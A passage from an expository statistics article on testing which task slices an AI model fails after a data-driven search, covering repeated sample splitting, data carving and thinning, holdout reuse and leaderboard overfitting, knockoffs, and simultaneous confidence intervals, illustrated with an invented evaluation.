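4. Repeat, for example 50 times, and take twice the median of each candidate's p-values.

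The doubling makes the method valid. If twice the median is at most α, the candidate had a corrected p-value of α/2 or less in at least half the splits. In any one split, the expected number of unrelated candidates with such a p-value is at most α/2. Each unrelated candidate has such a p-value in some share of the splits, and the expected sum of these shares is therefore also at most α/2. By Markov's inequality, the chance that any unrelated candidate's share reaches one half is at most α/2 divided by 1/2, which is α. The proof does not require the splits to be independent.

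In the invented evaluation, the pair's median z is 2.3 and its median corrected p-value is 0.098, so its combined p-value is about 0.20. This assumes the analyst carries the pair forward in every split. A candidate that the search misses in more than half the splits gets a combined p-value of 1.

Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann prefer a version that uses the best quantile between 5% and 100% instead of always using the median, and multiplies the result by about 4 to correct for that search. In their simulations it gave more convincing results than the doubled median, although it gives about 0.19 for the invented pair. It usually found slightly more real effects than a single split and made far fewer false reports, and the single split often exceeded its nominal 5% error rate. On real data from 287 DNA segments with 195 candidate sequence patterns, combining splits identified one significant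 pattern, while a single split found none.

Guo and Shah also note that a rule for combining splits that must hold under any dependence between them can be so conservative that a single split does better. The p-values from random splits are exchangeable, but *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that exchangeability does not allow a factor smaller than 2 in the similar rule of doubling the average p-value. Guo and Shah instead estimate how the combined statistic varies by repeating the procedure on subsamples of the data, and use ranks to impose the distribution that each single-split statistic should have under the null hypothesis. The error rate then approaches the intended level as the sample grows. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proposes a measure of how reproducible a p-value would be if someone repeated the random splitting.

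All of these methods repeat the search for every split, so the search cannot be informal. An analyst who has read the failures in one search half will remember them when searching the next.

### What splitting guarantees when other features matter

The holdout test of a plain gap between a slice and the remaining tasks is valid whichever other candidates the search carried forward. Those other candidates matter when the analyst wants to hold other features fixed. If the search carries forward "legal subject matter" but misses "long", a regression on the holdout will attribute the effect of length to the subject matter. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann therefore assume that the probability of the search keeping every feature that matters approaches one as the sample grows. Schultheiss, Renaux and Bühlmann (2021), in *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference*, call this screening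 property "rather delicate" to achieve in finite samples for the lasso, a common method of selecting variables. Without it, they explain, the tests concern each feature's role only among the selected features. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014), a review with accompanying software, adds that the property is not strictly necessary for valid p-values.

Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell avoid the assumption by changing what they estimate. They split the sample in half and use any procedure to choose a model of limited size on the first half. They then build confidence sets on the second half with the bootstrap or a normal approximation. They prove that these sets reach their stated coverage as the sample grows, uniformly over all selection procedures and a broad class of data distributions. The true relationship does not need to be linear, but the data must be independent draws from one distribution,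 and the proofs also rely on some technical conditions.

One of their targets is the increase in prediction error when the analyst removes a feature and reruns the entire selection and fitting procedure. For an evaluation, the analyst would build a predictor of failure on the search half, build another without "includes a table", and compare the two predictors' errors on the holdout. The confidence set covers the extra error from not having that feature. They recommend this measure over ordinary regression coefficients. Their results suggest that the normal approximation for those coefficients is very poor when there are many features.

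The guarantee applies to the model built on half the data, so splitting makes the inference more reliable but can make the predictions worse. The guarantee also holds only in large samples, and Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small ones, so it gives little assurance for a slice with 12 tasks in the holdout.

### Recovering some of the lost information

Splitting leaves the search half out of the test, even though selecting a candidate rarely uses up all the evidence in that half. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) introduced data carving to use the remaining evidence. The analyst searches one part of the data but tests on all of it, correcting only for the search having picked this candidate.

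Suppose the analyst carries a candidate forward only if its search-half z exceeds 2. Carving then computes z on all 400 tasks and works out how often an unrelated candidate that passed this cutoff would reach that value. If the search-half z were 3.5 and the holdout z were 2.3, carving would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.0008, against 0.0098 from the holdout alone. For the invented pair, with 2.3 in both halves, carving gives 0.016, which is larger than the p-value from the holdout alone. A search-half z of 2.3 is slightly below the average for unrelated candidates that pass the cutoff, so it counts mildly against the pair. Carving has more power than splitting overall, but it does not always give a smaller p-value.

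Carving requires a selection rule that the analyst can write down mathematically, which rules out hunches. The calculations can be difficult, and Neufeld and colleagues note that software for carving is not readily available in general. Schultheiss and colleagues combine carving with repeated splitting so that the results depend less on one random split.

Data thinning divides each observation instead of dividing the sample. Suppose Y is normal with mean μ and known variance σ². The analyst picks a fraction ε, draws random noise ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and sets

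$$Y^{\text{search}} = \varepsilon Y + \zeta, \qquad Y^{\text{test}} = Y - Y^{\text{search}}.$$

Because the two pieces are independent, the analyst can search the first in any way and still run a valid test on the second. The first piece contains a fraction ε of the information about μ.

This does not work for pass/fail outcomes, because the sum of two independent pieces that both vary takes at least three values. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) proves that no other way of recombining the pieces works either. Data fission, a related method that allows the pieces to be dependent, applies to pass/fail data, but Neufeld and colleagues warn that the inference can be surprisingly hard and needs special software.

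Analysts have two ways around this. One is to thin the z statistics, which are approximately normal in large slices, using noise with the same correlations as the statistics. Every slice then keeps its intended share of information for testing, whereas an unlucky split of the data can leave a slice with almost none. The other is to run the model several times on each task, search on some runs and test on the rest. This thins each task's failure count, but both sets of runs contain the same tasks. A slice that happens to contain hard tasks will therefore show a gap in both sets, and the conclusion applies only to the tasks that were run.

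### Using the same holdout again

Good tasks take a lot of work to write, so teams reuse their holdouts. If an analyst chooses k tests before seeing any results, correcting for k tests is enough, and the number of tasks needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to log k. But if the result of one test influences which candidate the analyst tests next, the holdout has become part of the search, and that correction may no longer be enough.

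*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as a slice's failure rate. If the search data and the holdout roughly agree, Thresholdout returns the value from the search data. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The analyst therefore learns little about the holdout except when a finding has failed to carry over. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that a holdout of n tasks can handle only on the order of n² such failed findings.

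Leaderboards with a single score can do much better. Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder, the organisers publish a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a clear margin, and the required test set again grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) showed that this advantage can disappear when a benchmark has several criteria that users may weight as they like. In the worst case, the required test set still grows in proportion to log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but in proportion to √k once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k. For 32,768 submissions, log k is about 10 and √k about 181, though the constant factors also matter. More criteria create more ways to be best, so many more submissions can set a record, and each record reveals something about the test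 set.

They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a "router" that sent every prompt to one of two language models according to a random rule. The attacker then built a final router that followed the majority vote of the rules whose routers appeared on the leaderboard. Under multi-criteria feedback, the leaderboard showed the scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all criteria. Under single-score feedback, it showed only new record scores. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others.

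| Benchmark | Leaderboard error, multi-criteria | Leaderboard error, single score | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |

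The leaderboard error is the 90th percentile, across 250 trials, of the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial.

Publishing less only partly solves the problem. Allouah and Duchi prove that the √k penalty remains even if the leaderboard names only an approximately best model. They also tried requiring each published result to improve on earlier ones by at least half a point under some weighting. On HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate was still 66.8% with multi-criteria feedback and 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins reduced the rate further but can hide real improvements.

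These are deliberate attacks and worst-case bounds, and evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. Allouah and Duchi cite replications of image benchmarks on fresh data, which largely preserved the relative progress of models, and a study of more than 100 Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. Most of that evidence comes from benchmarks with one main score, but a team that publishes failure rates for ten slices after every model update gives much more detailed feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development leads to overfitting under those conditions. When the result on a slice will determine how a training run is used, testing on fresh tasks is safer.

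## Knockoffs: comparing each feature with a synthetic copy

In the earlier example, legal tasks showed a 12-point gap only because more of them were long. Knockoffs address this problem by giving every feature a synthetic copy that has the same relationships to the other features but no effect on the outcome. The method then selects the features that predict failure clearly better than their copies. A feature counts as unrelated to failure if it adds nothing to what the other features already predict (the conditional null hypothesis).

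An analyst could instead fit a logistic regression with all the features and correct its p-values, but these can be badly wrong when there are many features. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) simulated yes/no outcomes for 500 observations with 200 features. A feature with no effect had a p-value below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of simulations, and below 0.001 in about 2%. The distortion is minor with 12 features and 400 tasks but not with hundreds of features, and knockoffs avoid it because they do not use p-values.

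### What a copy must satisfy

Let X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>p</sub> be the features and X̃<sub>1</sub>, …, X̃<sub>p</sub> their copies. Candès and colleagues require two things:

1. Swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all 2p columns unchanged. With two features, for example, swapping the second gives (X<sub>1</sub>, X̃<sub>2</sub>, X̃<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>), which must have the same distribution as (X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, X̃<sub>1</sub>, X̃<sub>2</sub>).
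2. Given the real features, the copies carry no information about the outcome. This holds automatically if the analyst builds them without looking at the outcomes.

The swap condition requires the copy of "legal subject matter" to occur with "long" as often as the real feature does. The copy will therefore also show a gap of about 12 points, so a gap that comes from length does not count as evidence for the real feature.

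The condition does not determine how closely a copy must resemble its own original. A real effect is easier to detect when the two are less alike.

### Copies for a fixed table of features

Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, introduced the method for linear regression. This version, called fixed-X, treats the table of features as given and requires only that the correlations match. If X is the table, with each column scaled to length 1, and Σ = XᵀX, the copies must satisfy

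$$\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X = \Sigma, \qquad X^{\top}\tilde X = \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s).$$

The copies then have the same correlations with one another as the originals have, and each copy has the same correlation with every other feature as its original has. The correlation between feature j and its own copy is 1 − s<sub>j</sub>, so the analyst wants each s<sub>j</sub> as close to 1 as possible. The formula for the copies is

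$$\tilde X = X\left(I - \Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(s)\right) + \tilde U C.$$

The first term mixes the original columns. The second adds new columns Ũ that are uncorrelated with all the originals, and the matrix C scales them so that the copies have the required correlations. Finding p such columns requires at least 2p tasks. 400 tasks are enough for 12 features, but the 276 single features and pairs would need 552. Barber and Candès extend the method to sample sizes between p and 2p by estimating the noise level and adding artificial outcomes.

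The fixed-X version accepts yes/no features, but it assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus normally distributed noise with constant variance. A pass/fail outcome violates this assumption, so the guarantee is at best approximate for task failures.

### Copies from the distribution of the features

The model-X version, which Candès and colleagues developed, instead lets the outcome depend on the features in any way but requires the analyst to know the features' joint distribution. The analyst draws the copies one at a time, sampling the copy of feature j from that feature's distribution given all the other real features and the copies already drawn.

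Suppose the only features are "legal" and "long", and the rates in the earlier example are the true ones. Half the tasks are long, and 40% of long tasks and 10% of short ones are legal. For each task, the analyst first draws the copy of "legal", which is "yes" with probability 40% if the task is long and 10% if it is short. The copy of "long" then depends on both "legal" and its copy:

| "Legal" and its copy | Chance that the copy of "long" is "yes" |
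|---|---|
| Both yes | 94% |
| One yes, one no | 73% |
| Both no | 31% |

These percentages follow from Bayes' rule. For example, if "legal" and its copy are both "yes", the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1). The table is symmetric in the two, so swapping them does not change the percentages.

### From importance scores to a selection

The analyst next fits a predictor of failure to all 2p columns, originals and copies together, and gives each feature a score W<sub>j</sub>. A common choice uses the lasso, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful columns to zero:

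$$W_j = |\hat b_j| - |\tilde b_j|,$$

where b̂<sub>j</sub> is the coefficient of the feature and b̃<sub>j</sub> that of its copy. A large positive score means that the real feature was much more useful than the copy.

With model-X copies, the score can come from almost any method, including a random forest, as long as swapping a feature with its copy reverses the sign of its score and leaves the other scores unchanged. This flexibility can reveal features that show no gap when examined alone. Candès and colleagues give an example where the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is 1. Neither flip predicts the outcome alone, but together they determine it, so a predictor that can represent the combination could detect both.

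If a feature is unrelated to failure, swapping it with its copy leaves the distribution of the whole dataset, including outcomes, unchanged. But the swap reverses the sign of the feature's score, so the score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The same argument works for any set of unrelated features, so given the sizes of all the scores, the signs of the unrelated features' scores behave like independent fair coin flips.

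Negative scores thus show how many false positives to expect. If three features score −1 or less, about three unrelated features probably score +1 or more. The rule known as knockoff+ picks the smallest threshold t for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

and selects every feature with a score of t or more. Here q is the target false discovery rate. The invented evaluation might give these scores:

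| Feature | W | Scores ≥ t | Scores ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than three steps | 3.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Includes a table | 2.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Long | 1.9 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Needs arithmetic | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cites several sources | 1.2 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Contains code | −0.8 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Legal subject matter | 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Asks for a list | −0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
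| Mentions a date | 0.4 | 7 | 2 | 0.43 |
| Contains a quotation | −0.3 | 7 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Names a person | 0.2 | 8 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Has a title | −0.1 | 8 | 4 | 0.63 |

Each row sets t to the size of that feature's score. At a target of 20%, the smallest threshold that passes is 1.2, so the method selects the top five features. At a target of 10%, it selects nothing.

The proof that the false discovery rate stays below q splits the false share of the selected list into two factors. If V<sub>+</sub> and V<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of unrelated features with scores of at least t and at most −t, then

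$$\text{false share} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \times \frac{V_+}{1 + V_-}.$$

The threshold rule keeps the first factor at or below q. The second averages at most 1 because V<sub>+</sub> and V<sub>−</sub> come from fair coin flips. This holds even though the analyst chooses t from the data, because the choice never depends on which scores beyond t are positive.

A limit on the false discovery rate applies to the list as a whole, not to each item on it, as *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (2026) points out for knockoffs. In the example, "cites several sources" and "more than three steps" are both on the list, but the first is probably a weaker finding.

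### Why the method needs a long list of real effects

The numerator of the ratio is at least 1, so selecting R features gives a ratio of at least 1/R. At q = 10%, the method must therefore select at least 10 features or none. The minimum is 5 at q = 20% and 20 at q = 5%. Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022) call this the threshold phenomenon in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*.

With 12 features and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selects features only if the ten scores largest in absolute value are all positive. If only three features matter and they have the three largest scores, the next seven must all be positive by chance, which happens less than 1% of the time. A 20% target is not much better in this case, because the method selects features only about a quarter of the time, and at least two fifths of those it selects are false discoveries. The false discovery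 rate is still only about 13%, because an empty list counts as having no false discoveries.

Barber and Candès also describe a version without the added 1, which would select the same five features at a 10% target. This version controls only a modified rate that adds 1/q to the number of selections in the denominator. With q = 10%, five selections that were all false would count as 5/15 instead of 5/5. If no feature mattered, this version would still select something at least half the time, because it does so whenever the score with the largest absolute value is positive.

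Other rules can also get results from a short list. *Derandomizing Knockoffs* (Ren, Wei and Candès, 2020) uses one that goes down the list from the largest score, selects the features with positive scores and stops at the v-th negative score. This keeps the expected number of false selections at or below v. With v = 1, it would select the same five features in the example. But if no feature mattered, it would still select at least one about half the time.

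Luo and colleagues developed a calibrated version of knockoffs that retests the features the original procedure missed. It calculates how much of the allowed false discovery rate the original procedure leaves unused and uses that to test each missed feature separately. It keeps every feature that knockoffs select, so its power is never lower. In a simulated set of drug trials with 1,000 possible effects, ten of them real, ordinary knockoffs outperformed Benjamini–Hochberg by a wide margin at a 20% target but performed poorly at stricter ones. The calibrated version outperformed both. Luo and colleagues implemented it for fixed-X knockoffs, which also assume normally distributed noise, and they describe a model-X version.

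For 12 features, the conditional randomisation test of Candès and colleagues is probably more useful. The analyst redraws one feature for every task from its distribution given the other features, recomputes an importance score, and repeats this many times. The feature's p-value is the share of all the scores, including the real feature's score, that are at least as large as the real feature's score. Holm's procedure can then correct the 12 p-values, and it doesn't require a minimum number of selections. The test needs the same knowledge of the features' distribution as model-X knockoffs, and much more computation. Candès and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive for hundreds of thousands of features, but it is manageable for 12. In their simulations, the test had more power than knockoffs.

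### Yes/no features and an unknown distribution

Nobody knows the joint distribution of real task features exactly. Twelve yes/no features can form 4,096 combinations, so a fully general distribution has 4,095 unknown probabilities. That is far too many to estimate from 400 tasks, so the analyst has to assume a simpler distribution.

One simplification is to match only the means and correlations, producing what Candès and colleagues call second-order knockoffs. If the analyst draws the copies from a normal distribution, the copy of a yes/no column contains values such as 0.37, so the swap condition fails. A random forest, for example, could tell the copy from the original column of zeros and ones. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, nevertheless used this approximation on 219 yes/no mutations in HIV samples, and report that in practice such copies often affect power but not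 the false discovery rate.

Other constructions produce yes/no copies. *Sequential knockoffs for continuous and categorical predictors* (2020) draws each copy from a penalised regression that predicts the feature from the others. This suits task features well but relies on accurate regressions. *Metropolized Knockoff Sampling* (2019) gives an exact method for yes/no variables with a known distribution in which each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours on a grid. For 100 variables, it took about 12 seconds per copy. *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019) shows that copies can be exact even when the analyst knows only the general form of the distribution and not its parameters.

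According to *Model-free High Dimensional Mediator Selection with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025), the R package for model-X knockoffs accepts only continuous features, although the theory covers any kind. It is also unclear how accurate the estimated distribution must be for the guarantee to hold. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) notes that researchers have questioned whether copies generated in practice are valid in finite samples.

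Labelling a task's features doesn't require running the model, so an evaluation team can estimate the features' distribution from thousands of tasks that the model has never attempted, provided those tasks resemble the ones in the evaluation. A team that generates tasks from templates can set each feature by an independent coin flip. It then knows the distribution exactly and can make valid copies with a second set of flips.

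Clustered tasks break another assumption of the model-X version, that the rows of the table are independent. If an evaluation has four tasks about each document, "legal subject matter" has the same value for all four. Copies drawn separately for each task would vary within a document, which would distinguish them from the real feature. The analyst would have to draw copies for whole documents at once, which requires a model of how features vary across documents.

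### Near-duplicate features

Copies are also less useful when features are strongly correlated. If two features have a correlation of 0.95 and the fixed-X version uses the same s for both, s can be at most 0.1, so each feature has a correlation of at least 0.9 with its own copy. The predictor can hardly tell a feature from its copy, and even an important feature may get a score close to zero. *Whiteout* (2021) derives upper limits on the power of any fixed-X knockoff method for some correlated designs. Model-X copies have the same difficulty. The exact sampler for yes/no variables on a grid produced copies closer to their originals as the dependence between neighbours grew.

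An analyst can avoid this by treating near-duplicates as one group. The copies then need to satisfy the swap condition only for whole groups, so each copy can differ more from its original. *Controlling FDR in selecting group-level simultaneous signals from multiple data sources* (2023) gives a sequential construction for such groups and recommends it for the several yes/no columns that encode one categorical variable. In the invented evaluation, the five cutoffs for step count would form one group. The method could then report that step count matters, but not which cutoff does. Grouping also shortens the list of candidates, which makes the minimum of five or ten selections harder to reach.

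### Pairs and triples

An analyst can't extend the method to combinations by adding all 2,036 candidates as columns and making a copy of each. "More than three steps, with a table" is determined by its two features, and "more than three steps" is determined by its two slices, with and without a table. Every column is therefore a function of other columns, adds no information to them, and counts as unrelated to failure, even if step count causes every failure. Candès and colleagues describe the same problem with three variables, one of which is the difference between the other two. The only valid copy of a column determined by the others is the column itself, so its score is always zero.

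The analyst can instead make copies of the 12 base features and compare pairs. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) takes this approach. It trains a predictor on the originals and copies and measures how strongly each pair interacts, meaning how much the two together affect the prediction beyond the sum of their separate effects. Twelve features and their copies form 66 pairs of originals, 132 pairs of an original with another feature's copy, and 66 pairs of copies. The estimated false share among the reported pairs of originals is

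$$\frac{N_{\text{mixed}} - N_{\text{copies}}}{N_{\text{originals}}},$$

where each N is the number of pairs of that type above the threshold. If nothing matters, all pairs are about equally likely to pass, so the numerator is on average half the number of mixed pairs that pass, which matches the number of false pairs of originals. Pairs with one important member are covered as well, because an important feature paired with an unrelated one should look like the same feature paired with the copy of the unrelated one.

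The coin-flip proof does not carry over directly to this rule, because each copy appears in many pairs and the rule leaves out the added 1. The rule also tests only for interactions, and a pair can have a large gap without one. For example, this happens if step count and tables each raise the failure rate and their effects add up. An ordinary knockoff analysis of the 12 features could then report both features, and the analyst would not need to report the pair.

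### Different copies, different selections

The copies in the model-X version are random, so two analysts with the same data can select different features. Splitting the data at random has a similar effect, but each knockoff run uses all the tasks. In their HIV analysis, Ren and Barber applied the method 50 times to the same 1,840 samples. A substantial number of the mutations were selected in some runs but not others.

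Ren, Wei and Candès suggested repeating the procedure with new copies and keeping the features selected in at least half the runs. If each run makes at most v false selections on average, the combined list contains at most 2v on average. They consider this bound too conservative, and prove that it falls to v with 31 runs if the chance that an unrelated feature is selected in a given number of runs decreases as that number rises. Their proof does not cover the false discovery rate.

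Ren and Barber closed that gap by weighting each selection. In each run, a selected feature receives

$$e_j = \frac{p}{1 + \#\{k : W_k \le -T\}},$$

where T is that run's threshold, and an unselected one receives zero. These weights are a relaxed form of e-values, so their averages over many runs still support a valid test. The analyst finds the largest k for which k features have an average weight of at least p/(qk), and reports those k features. This controls the false discovery rate at q for any number of runs.

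With this method, the selected features hardly depended on the random copies. In the HIV data, almost every mutation was selected either nearly every time or almost never. The method selected fewer mutations on average than ordinary knockoffs, but a comparison with known resistance mutations suggested that a smaller share of its selections were false. In simulations, it had about the same power as ordinary knockoffs when effects were strong, and less when they were weak.

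The minimum list length still applies after averaging, because no weight can exceed p and k must therefore be at least 1/q. In the invented evaluation at a 20% target, a list of five features passes only if all five receive the maximum weight of 12 in every run. In a list of ten, each feature needs an average weight of at least 6 across runs.

### Why shuffled labels are not knockoffs

Some methods create fake features, called decoys, by shuffling labels across tasks. Repantis and colleagues shuffle each feature's labels separately, measure the decoys' gaps and use them to set a threshold for the real features. They state that their method borrows the idea of synthetic comparisons from knockoffs but lacks their formal guarantees.

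A shuffled column has the right number of "yes" labels but no relationship to the other features. In the legal example, the real "legal subject matter" feature has a gap of 12 points because of length, and a knockoff copy would also show about 12 points. The shuffled version has an expected gap of zero, so comparing against it can make the real feature look important even though it adds nothing once length is known. (For the marginal null hypothesis, that finding is correct.) Shuffling columns separately does produce valid copies when the features are independent of one another, as with features set by coin flips.

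Barber and Candès ran a simulation with 300 observations and 100 positively correlated features, 30 of which affected the outcome. They compared knockoffs with shuffled features, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. At a 20% target, the false discovery rate was 45.6% with shuffled features and 12.3% with knockoffs. They shuffled whole rows, which preserved the correlations among the shuffled features but not their correlations with the 30 features that affected the outcome. The other 70 real features were still correlated with those 30, so the shuffled features were a poor comparison for them.

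Applying the knockoff+ threshold to decoy scores does not provide the missing guarantee either. Zhang (2026) shows in *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* that the threshold can fail even if every unrelated score is equally likely to be positive or negative, because the signs also have to be independent of one another. In one example with 11 unrelated scores, one hidden coin flip sets every score's chance of being positive to either 90% or 10%. At a 10% target, the rule reports a false discovery whenever the ten scores largest in absolute value are all positive, which happens 17.4% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed and all share the same positive correlation, however small, the false discovery rate approaches 50% as the number of unrelated scores grows.

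## Confidence intervals for a gap chosen because it was large

Knockoffs, like the earlier corrections, identify features related to failure but do not estimate how much difference each one makes. A developer deciding whether to train on multi-step table problems also needs to know the size of the gap. In the invented evaluation, the gap is 18.7 points, and the usual 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from 7.5 to 29.8 points.

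Intervals built this way would contain the true gap 95% of the time if the analyst had named the pair in advance, but they often miss it after a search. Suppose an analyst reports a slice only if its z is above 2.58. If the slice's true gap is zero, every reported interval is wrong, because its lower end is at least 0.6 standard errors above zero. If the true gap is one standard error (5.7 points), the interval contains it in 56% of the reported cases, and if the true gap is two standard errors, in 91%.

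### Three guarantees

Write θ<sub>j</sub> for the true gap of candidate j and C<sub>j</sub> for its interval. Simultaneous coverage means that all the intervals in the family are right at once, with high probability:

$$P(\theta_j \in C_j \text{ for every candidate } j) \ge 95\%.$$

If all the intervals are right, so is the reported one, however the analyst picked it. Conditional coverage instead concerns only the cases in which the analyst reports a given candidate:

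$$P(\theta_j \in C_j \mid j \text{ reported}) \ge 95\%.$$

An interval computed from a holdout keeps its stated coverage even when the gap was chosen because it was large, since the holdout outcomes played no part in the choice. The false coverage rate, which Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed in 2005, is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. It is the counterpart of the false discovery rate for intervals.

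Simultaneous coverage of 95% keeps the false coverage rate at or below 5%, because a reported interval can be wrong only when at least one interval in the family is wrong. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) prove in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* that 95% conditional coverage does the same if it is conditional on the whole reported list. Given any particular list, each interval has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the expected share of wrong intervals is at most 5%, and it remains so when averaged over all the lists the search could have produced.

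### Covering every candidate at once

The simplest simultaneous intervals use the Bonferroni correction. With 2,036 candidates, each interval extends 4.2 standard errors on either side of its estimate, so the winning pair's interval runs from −5.4 to 42.7 points. The data are therefore compatible with no gap and with a gap more than twice the estimate.

Overlap among the candidates can narrow the interval a little. Let K be the 95th percentile of the largest error across the family, with each candidate's error measured in its own standard errors. If every interval extends K standard errors either side of its estimate, there is a 95% chance that all of them contain their true values. If K were 4.1, the cutoff assumed earlier for the permutation maxima, the pair's interval would run from −4.7 to 42.0 points.

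Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, developed this idea for regression, where selection changes the quantity being estimated. In the earlier example, the coefficient of "legal subject matter" is 12 points in a model with no other features and zero in a model that also contains "long". Twelve features appear in 4,095 possible models with 24,576 coefficients between them. The PoSI constant (for "post-selection inference") is the smallest K for which

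$$P\Big(\max_{M}\,\max_{j \in M} |t_{j\cdot M}| \le K\Big) \ge 95\%,$$

where t<sub>j·M</sub> is the error in the estimated coefficient of feature j in model M, divided by its standard error. The errors in the chosen model can never exceed the maximum over all models, so intervals of K standard errors are valid whichever model the analyst chooses. The choice can involve plots, several algorithms or a change of mind, and the analyst never has to describe it.

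This generality makes the intervals wide. Berk and colleagues show that K grows at a rate between √(log p) and √p, where p is the number of features, depending on how the features are correlated. An analyst who always picks the model with the most significant coefficient needs the full K, so no smaller constant is valid for every selection method. Correcting only for the features in the chosen model is not enough. *Inference post region selection* (2025) notes that a selection procedure may tend to choose models in which an interval is wrong.

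The analyst can lower K by restricting the set of models without looking at the outcomes. For example, allowing at most three features leaves 804 coefficients instead of 24,576. The theory assumes normally distributed outcomes with equal variance and an independent estimate of that variance. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) notes that PoSI had until then been developed only for continuous outcomes, so using it for pass/fail tasks is an approximation.

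### Bootstrap bounds for many slices

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct simultaneous bounds directly for slices, and their method accepts pass/fail outcomes. They measure a slice's disparity, its failure rate minus a target such as the overall rate. For the winning pair, the disparity from the overall rate is 54% − 40% = 14 points. The gap is larger because it compares the pair only with the other tasks, while the overall rate includes the pair.

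An interval requires knowing how estimates vary around the true gaps, which a shuffle would remove. The bootstrap approximates this variation by drawing whole tasks with replacement, which keeps each task's features and outcome together. In its basic form, the algorithm for a lower bound is:

1. Draw a new sample of n tasks, with replacement, from the n original tasks.
2. For each slice, subtract the original disparity from the disparity in the new sample. Multiply the difference by the slice's share of tasks in the original sample and by its share in the new one.
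3. Record the largest result across all slices.
4. Repeat, for example 500 times, and let t* be the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
5. The lower bound for each slice is its original disparity minus t*/P², where P is its share of the original tasks.

Without the multiplication in step 2, the bootstrap would fail because estimates for tiny slices vary so much. But the multiplication makes the bounds for small slices nearly useless. The margin for a slice with 5% of the tasks is 25 times as wide as the margin for a slice with 25%, whereas with ordinary standard errors it would be only about 2.2 times as wide.

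Cherian and Candès fix this by dividing each result in step 2 by a scale factor ŝ, and then using t*ŝ/P² as the margin in step 5. In the version they recommend,

$$\hat s = \max(P, p_*)^{3/2} \times \hat\sigma,$$

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the outcomes over all tasks and p<sub>*</sub> is a minimum share that the analyst chooses, such as 1%. For slices above that share the margin becomes t*σ̂/√P, which shrinks with slice size just as an ordinary standard error does. Below the minimum share, margins still widen quickly. Rescaling also makes the bounds for the largest slices somewhat looser.

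The bounds provably reach their stated coverage as the number of observations grows, for any finite collection of slices and many infinite ones. In simulations with 400 observations, bounds meant to hold simultaneously in 90% of trials did so in only 84.5% to 86%. With 1,600 observations, they did so in 88% to 91%. The invented evaluation has 400 tasks, so its bootstrap bounds would probably be slightly too narrow. If its tasks were clustered by document, the analyst would also have to resample whole documents.

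Their best-known example, an audit of COMPAS, flags groups instead of computing these bounds. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and they examined its false positives on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age (a later section of the paper gives 48). They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five points above average, using Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% false discovery rate because they considered a false alarm less harmful than a false assurance of fairness. The procedure flagged nearly every group of people under 25. A flag means that a group's disparity probably exceeds five points, but it doesn't provide a confidence interval for the disparity.

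They did compute simultaneous 90% intervals for another measure, the share of people rated high-risk who went on to reoffend. Each interval compared one group with white defendants as a whole. The 90% confidence applies to all the intervals at once, so a reader can pick out any group afterwards without a further correction. With simultaneous intervals, an analyst can also report that a model has no large weakness on a slice if the slice's whole interval lies close to zero.

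### Intervals for a reported list

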